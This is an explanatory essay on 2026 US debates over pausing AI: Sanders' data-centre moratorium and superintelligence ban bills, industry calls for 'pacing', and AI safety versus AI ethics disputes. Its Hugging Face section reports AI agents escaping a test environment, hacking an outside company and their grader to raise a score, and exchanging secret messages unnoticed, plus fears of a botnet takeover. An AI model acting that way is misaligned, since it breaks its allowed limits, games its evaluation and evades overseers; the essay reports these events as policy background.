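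The bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The United States does not have these laws, and it is hard to think of a country that does. When the bill took effect, American suppliers could not sell chips for new AI data centres at home or, in practice, anywhere else. If officials could enforce the export rule, it would slow AI development far more than the construction ban alone.

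The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's finances, energy, water, pollution and wages, and would let the Secretary inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would not have to list which models a site is training, so they would be more useful to people worried about electricity bills than to inspectors checking compliance with a pause.

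The bill's opening section quotes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Superintelligence Statement at length. It also cites warnings about AI from ten people. Nine are company leaders or billionaires, such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, and the tenth is Geoffrey Hinton. The section cites nobody known for research on biased algorithms or police AI, although the bill's conditions include privacy and civil rights.

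The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders worried that a few billionaires would make decisions about the economy, democracy and the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance by immigration police, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, concerns that most campaigners in AI ethics would share.

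Food & Water Watch immediately urged Congress to pass the bill. National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) endorsed it. The AAUP objected to universities' expensive contracts with AI companies and to the concentration of power in a few firms, and it rejected the idea that people must choose between good union jobs and democratic control of technology. The AI Now Institute lists the bill as a strong example of a federal moratorium, but the bill lacks two provisions the institute favours in its guide, a time limit and a clause that protects stricter state and local rules if a moratorium comes with federal regulations.

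The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium could lead to rationed access to digital services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The bill had almost no prospect of passing a Republican Congress.

### Whether the halt would slow dangerous AI

Some people in AI safety were delighted. At the San Francisco protest, organiser Michaël Trazzi and others repeatedly told the crowd that Sanders was on their side. They needed allies, since research by the Seismic Foundation, which promotes AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, who was pleased that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

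Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the non-profit Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's concerns but opposes his proposed halt. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she notes that Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of their energy and land use. Companies kept building in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She expects an American halt to push construction towards countries with weaker environmental rules, and would rather the United States kept the influence that comes with hosting the sites.

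Singapore is an imperfect comparison, because it could not stop its neighbours from buying chips. The United States has much more control over the supply of advanced chips, and the export rule would use it. Purser accepts this, but thinks that control is slowly weakening as countries such as China develop their own chips. She objects to using it for American labour and environmental goals that other governments may not share. Chinese chipmakers already held 41% of their home market for AI chips in early 2026, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. If they catch up within a few years, an export ban would cause only a short delay.

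The bill also does nothing about computers that companies already own. Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of computing power and uses 300 for training and 700 for customers. These numbers are invented, but they show how much room is left:

1. The developer moves 300 megawatts from customers to training, which doubles the computing power available for training.
2. Its researchers make training twice as efficient each year, a fourfold gain over two years.
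3. After two years without any new construction, its training runs can be 2 × 4 = 8 times as large in effective compute.

If construction had continued and computing power had tripled each year, the same developer could have managed a training run 9 × 4 = 36 times as large without taking computing power from its customers. So the halt would slow training a good deal but not stop it. Pause campaigners who want no larger training runs would still need a limit on training itself. The ban on upgrades might help if it stopped companies from replacing old chips with new ones, but the bill does not define an upgrade.

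Purser would rather Congress took separate steps to require tests of frontier models, protect whistleblowers and tighten chip exports. She calls the bill's conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and says that combining so many problems makes it less likely that Congress solves any of them. She also warns that the bill could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties, although she thinks it might instead push Republicans to take regulation more seriously. In 2024, Dean Ball had given the AI safety movement a similar warning about its partners.

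One reader replied to Purser that the bill could still help build a coalition, because it introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the idea of catastrophic risk while also seriously addressing their own worries. The reader compared this to the movement for building more homes, in which property developers and socialists detest each other but work for the same reforms.

Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that people in AI safety were already a "very junior partner". He agreed with the analyst Anton Leicht that environmental and labour groups have larger memberships and lobbies, and will get their way when the partners have to choose. He noted that Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" about deepfakes and electricity bills, not extinction, and wondered whether safety concerns would survive when she succeeded Sanders as leader of the left.

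Some evidence for this came in June. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) summarises the bill in almost the same words as the March announcement, but replaces the mention of the future of humanity with "long-term economic and social stability". Her office may simply have preferred a calmer phrase, since a summary is not the text of the law. Sanders went the other way in September and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

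Hashim still did not want AI safety to give up on the left. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass strong rules written by experts, and that popular anger at AI companies might be the only way to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda.

Some opponents of data centres also disliked the bill's politics. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but warns that rural conservatives could come to see it as someone else's cause. A Republican legislator led a bipartisan push for a moratorium in Michigan, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted local authorities to be able to limit construction. These conservatives mostly want the residents who live near a data centre to decide on it. A bill about union jobs, climate change and sharing wealth gives them several reasons not to support it. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, though,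 said the bill was getting at a "real concern".

### The dispute in AI ethics

The AI Now Institute endorsed the demand without discussing extinction, while several of the best-known critics of the 2023 pause letter attacked Sanders for talking about it. Their criticism began before there was a bill. *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney 2025), published in Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's newsletter, criticised a report in which Sanders's Senate committee predicted that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The committee had asked ChatGPT for the analysis, interviewed no workers, and relied on predictions by Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose companies benefit if people think AI can do everyone's job. The newsletter praised the report's proposals for a 32-hour week and stronger unions.

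In March 2026 Sanders published a video of himself questioning Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) objected that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, so Claude's alarming answers revealed little about the industry. Timnit Gebru called privacy a real problem but wrote that Sanders's job now "seems to be lobbying for Anthropic".

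That is hard to reconcile with the bill he introduced the same month, which would have stopped Anthropic and its rivals from building the data centres they wanted. But Gebru's complaint was broader. In a November podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that when technology leaders warn that AI may kill everyone, they really mean that it will bring utopia if the right people, meaning themselves, control it. In October she described the result as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

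Gebru also told Gil Duran that AI data centres do great environmental damage and are not really necessary, so she could easily support a halt to building them. She and Sanders seem to agree about data centres, though she rejects one of his main reasons for a halt.

In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, to a panel on the existential threat of AI that Sanders had hosted a week earlier. His guests included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI safety researcher David Krueger. Bender and Hanna mocked much of what the panel said, but they and Maréchal, a policy researcher, also made a serious argument about responsibility. Maréchal disliked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Everyone understands that people decide whether to build and use a bomb, she said, whereas the panel blamed the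 AI itself. Hanna thought Krueger was excusing the people who connect unreliable software to important systems.

Krueger had said that AI companies were deliberately designing systems to act without human oversight, and Bender admitted that he seemed to hold them partly responsible. A company can be to blame for building something it cannot control, so fear of losing control need not excuse anyone. Bender also described AI agents as text generators that take random actions through other software, but that description was out of date by 2026, when agents were hacking companies.

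Maréchal's warning about alliances is harder to answer. She said that progressives in Washington were treating effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction, as allies because both groups were fighting technology executives on the right. Effective altruists were putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and she thought this made the alliance look more sensible than it was. She objected to some of what Sanders did, but she had attended his press conference with union leaders and found it impressive, apart from a few remarks about extinction.

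Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He said that many union members see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance, and that unions have no single policy demand comparable to a pause. A reader of Transformer argued instead that people on the left might believe a warning about extinction from Sanders that they would dismiss from a company, because nobody suspects him of promoting technology companies.

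Leigh Phillips defended Sanders from the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He accepted that companies exaggerate but argued that the dangers were also real, and wanted unions and government regulation to confront them together. Like Maréchal, he wanted the left to focus on labour, but they disagreed about whether warning of catastrophe helps or harms that work.

### Rival candidates

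AI safety advocates and progressives took opposite sides in the congressional primaries in North Carolina and California. In North Carolina, Sanders backed Nida Allam, and she lost narrowly in March to Valerie Foushee, who had the support of a campaign fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson.

Campaign spending made the quarrel worse. The reader of Transformer who admired Sanders predicted that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Allam. He added that some had liked Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, while OpenAI was spending against him, but became neutral when Anthropic began supporting him. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people firmly committed to a pause. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who both worked in AI safety, had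 made much the same charge in 2023.

The two sides did not always choose opposing candidates. The New York Sun's *Bernie Sanders’s Outside Group Endorses Pro-AI Safety Candidate* reported that a group associated with Sanders had endorsed Bores in a crowded Manhattan primary, where the AI industry was spending millions of dollars on ads against him. The group gave up little by endorsing him, since Bores's opponents were also Sanders's. In North Carolina, backing the same candidate would have required one side to give up its preferred one, and neither did.

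Sanders had not yet persuaded the Democratic Party either. In August, Axios asked likely presidential candidates about his proposed AI pause and a moratorium on data centres, and got no direct answers (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

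## June to December 2026: AI companies call for a slowdown and a ban bill is announced

While Sanders was failing to get an answer from other Democrats, slowing AI down gained support among the people who build it. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but in June it argued that the leading developers needed a way to pause together. By mid-September, the heads of some rival companies had joined its call for a slower pace, which was much less than pause campaigners wanted. Sanders, meanwhile, had announced a bill that would immediately halt advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence.

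### Anthropic asks for a brake

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, published *When AI Builds Itself* on 4 June. They argued that AI was already speeding up AI development, and that the industry might be approaching "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. They wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work, so that alignment research and society could catch up (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). On CNN, Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

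Anthropic did not offer to stop by itself. According to Washinmura's *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026), it argued that competitors would speed up if one company paused, so several leading companies, particularly in the United States and China, would have to halt together under rules that outsiders could verify. The Stop the AI Race protesters had reasoned similarly in March, but they wanted each company to promise to stop if the others did, whereas Anthropic described a joint halt as desirable.

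The Internet Governance Project (2026), which studies internet policy, saw this as a revival of the 2023 pause letter. It noted that humanity had survived the three years since, and that US unemployment was only 4.3% despite forecasts that AI would eliminate everyone's job. Low unemployment counts against the job forecasts, but it is poor evidence on whether people could control AI that builds its own successors, because nobody had built such a system by then.

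### The Hugging Face attack and the July letter

In July the public learned that AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on an internal test. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that more than 1,000 agents worked out how to reach the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, one of which read "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their AI had also hacked other companies' systems.

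On 28 July, days after news of the attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

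That evening *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, showed 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of how many people signed at the three companies with the most signatures. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
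|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Half of these signatures came from Anthropic, which had made the June proposal, and about 96% of the staff at the three companies did not sign. But the signatories were unusually senior. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Almost nobody from Musk's xAI seems to have signed.

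Dean Ball signed too, although he had opposed SB 1047 and the Superintelligence Statement. By July he was working at OpenAI. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His position changed less than it seems, since he could support the tools and still oppose using them.

Even the signatories from OpenAI disagreed about what the tools were for. Micah Carroll thought countries might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who writes as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Mowshowitz approvingly pointed out that the wording allowed both to sign. He thought the statement had won much of its support by separating preparation from action, and "pacing" from "pausing".

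Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought this vagueness was a fault. He called the statement progress, but "decent by the standards of 2024". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a 90% chance of killing everyone on it, officials would close it immediately, and the engineers would look foolish if they began by praising the better commutes. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could hold back self-improving machines. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

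The institute had nevertheless started some of the work the signatories wanted. It found, as Mowshowitz mentions, that anyone with enough information about a model's run can reproduce its internal numbers exactly. An inspector could therefore, in principle, check a company's account of what its chips were doing by repeating a sample of the work and comparing the results. Abolitionists and reformers in AI safety both need such checks, because neither a ban nor a slowdown will last if governments can't tell who is cheating.

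One reader of Mowshowitz's post expected the statement to fail. He argued that employees' letters work when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return, but this one was aimed at a government that did not want to give international bodies control of AI. He compared the employees to the physicists who had little influence when they opposed the nuclear weapons they had built.

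### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than either document and called for a slower pace now. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, in which agents in a badly aligned swarm sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

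He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
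2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support because some forms of it are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step is where development would actually slow down, and Amodei could not deliver that by himself.

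Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also defended his refusal to pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a serious degree, he wrote, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that today's models are good subjects for this research, and that an extra year or two of it before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

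The slowdown Amodei wants is larger than it may seem. If the botnet swarm counts as a critical level and is twelve months away, delaying it by one year would mean slowing progress to half its current speed, and delaying it by two years would mean slowing to a third. If the swarm is only six months away, the same delays would require slowing to a third or a fifth. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, so even the mildest of these cuts would undo that acceleration. Amodei's promise that progress "will still seem fast" may be true, but no company had offered to slow down that much.

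Amodei's argument about timing reflects the oldest disagreement in AI safety. He thinks researchers can learn safety only from models capable of going wrong. Yudkowsky thinks engineers can't learn that way, because they will get no second chance after the first real failure. The Hugging Face attack gives each view a little support. OpenAI survived it and investigators learned from it, as Amodei would expect. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents were out of control, so it can't count on catching a larger failure.

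### Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Trump

Two days after the essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call. An Associated Press story published by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), names Altman, Musk and Amodei as leaders at odds with Trump over his resistance to more government oversight.

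OpenAI's conduct was harder to interpret. Altman said the company had halted some work to deal with its alignment problems, and he postponed its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on 29 September Altman presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, while the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Musk had already supported a slowdown by signing the 2023 pause letter, but he kept building AI afterwards.

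Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the clearest opponent among the company heads. On the day his chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia and Microsoft in defending openly released models as the path to safety.

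In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", described its development as a race with China, and said he would call it "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. A week later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but does not require companies to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

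Zuckerberg found those terms acceptable and signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he said the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Amodei also signed and called the accord "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as an end point, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility". At the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls for cooperation despite the progress he had made with Xi Jinping at their summit. Amodei's third step depends on such cooperation.

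### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. OpenAI released its Astra model that day, and its president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

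The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. It would work roughly like this:

1. Developing or deploying superintelligence becomes illegal, with no end date.
2. A pause begins at once on other advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with at least 10^25 calculations. That is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047.
3. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence hires staff and writes safety rules. The pause ends when it has done both.
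4. After that, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It submits its plans before development and gets final approval before release.
5. The department watches for dangerous abilities and supervises their removal. It also supervises the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody builds.

A person who breaks the ban or evades the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it. The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries and could use export controls.

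The definition of superintelligence may be the bill's weakest point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might conclude that the best models of 2026 already qualify. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat people in most domains, which is a stricter definition but still vague.

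The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify the system's own functions. Amodei's essay implies that current models are already capable of significant deception. Casar insisted that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably expects the department to apply the wording less broadly than its literal meaning allows.

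The condition for ending the pause also gives the president a great deal of power, since he would nominate the new department's head. A president who wanted faster AI development could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who disliked the department could unintentionally prolong the pause by leaving it half empty.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Associated Press quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and did not want anyone to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was friendly toward the bill but did not endorse it. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress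 to act but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replied to the companies that someone racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

The next table sets the bill beside the proposals that came from the industry and the White House.

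| | Would it slow development now? | Who would check? | What happens to a company that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | Nobody yet. Governments would first build the tools | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan | Yes, if companies and governments agree on limits | Evaluators inside each company | Nothing, until governments pass a law |
| White House accord | No | The companies, their boards and outside evaluators | Nothing, though Trump calls it "morally binding" |
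| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, above 10^25 calculations | A federal department | It could lose its right to exist |

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

In June, Anthropic's rivals and some White House officials accused it of using safety as a pretext to slow competitors down. Singapore Law Watch published a related doubt about the company, which had raised the alarm while seeking a valuation of a trillion dollars. By late September, Anthropic's draft prospectus pointed to a valuation of more than two trillion dollars, and in it the company warned investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People on opposite sides of AI policy distrust the company for similar reasons. Gebru and other critics in AI ethics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction helps the industry escape regulation.

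Whether a slowdown would protect the leading company depends on the kind of limit. If that company trains with 400 units of effective compute and its rival with 100, and both amounts would normally quadruple each year, the rival is one year behind.

| Rule for the next year | Leader after a year | Rival after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,600 | 400 |
| Nobody may grow more than twofold | 800 | 200 |
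| Nobody may go above 400 | 400 | 400 |

Under the speed limit, the rival needs two years to reach the leader's current level, so the leader's head start doubles. A newcomer also can't catch up by growing faster than the leader, as newcomers usually do. Under the ceiling on size, the head start disappears within a year. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore much stronger against speed limits than against a ceiling. Amodei gave his critics support for it when he promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading companies would find the ban bill's pause harder to welcome, since it stops them first. The bill's charters could favour them later, because large companies can best afford the paperwork.

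Amodei has a good reply to the suspicion that companies want to agree among themselves and avoid a law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production, so the leading developers may not be able to slow down together without government permission. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned the same obstacle when he signed the July statement. A company that wanted to avoid a law would be unlikely to propose a plan that depends on one. Amodei also wants governments to force other companies to accept embedded evaluators.

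The accord gives the critics better evidence. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, and Sacks called it a success on the day it was signed. Casar objected that relying on an industry's voluntary commitments, based on its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office listed earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

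### Reactions in AI safety and AI ethics

Safety reformers mostly welcomed the change and asked for firmer commitments. Several developers had temporarily slowed some of their work after the summer's incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Amodei had earlier raised a similar question about what anyone would do with a pause, but Adler addressed his complaint to the companies.

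Pause campaigners had more reason to feel that events had proved them right, and they kept asking for more. PauseAI's British campaign grew quickly that autumn, and by November even Christiano was calling for a pause. Amodei had moved closer to the campaigners over the summer, but in November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he said he believed developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

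People in AI ethics gained less from these events. In September, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had asked for regulation that did not depend on the industry's permission, which is close to Casar's complaint and would rule out an accord like Trump's. Gebru made her charge of regulatory capture in October, after the companies had signed Trump's accord. An ethics reformer could approve of giving outsiders an employee's access, because auditors of biased software have struggled for years to get any access. But as Amodei describes their job, the embedded evaluators would look at alignment, safety commitments and incidents, not at whose faces or dialects a model handles badly.

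For general-purpose AI, at least, the ban bill is closer than the companies' proposals to what abolitionists in AI ethics want. In 2024 Gebru and Torres urged researchers not to attempt general AI at all, and a ban on systems that match people across many tasks would forbid much the same thing. There is no sign that either of them endorsed the bill. The sponsors' summary does not mention discrimination, police or workers, whereas the data centre bill required privacy and civil rights protections before its halt could be lifted. Face-matching software needs far less computing power than the ban bill's threshold, so police could keep using it during the pause.

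### What had happened by early December

Anthropic had carried out part of Amodei's first step. Embedded evaluators were working at the company, and METR had published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was moving. The second step was still mostly unimplemented. In November Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize this over time. On the third step, he welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

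California acted sooner than Congress. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies.

Sanders had spent part of that month gathering support. He and AI experts briefed other senators, and he spoke at a conference in Washington that Steve Bannon also attended. He and Casar published the text of their bill on 23 September. Stan describes this as its introduction, but Roll Call noted that afternoon that the bill had no number yet, and there is no sign of a hearing or a vote since. The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It will lapse if that Congress has not passed it by the end of its term in early January 2027.
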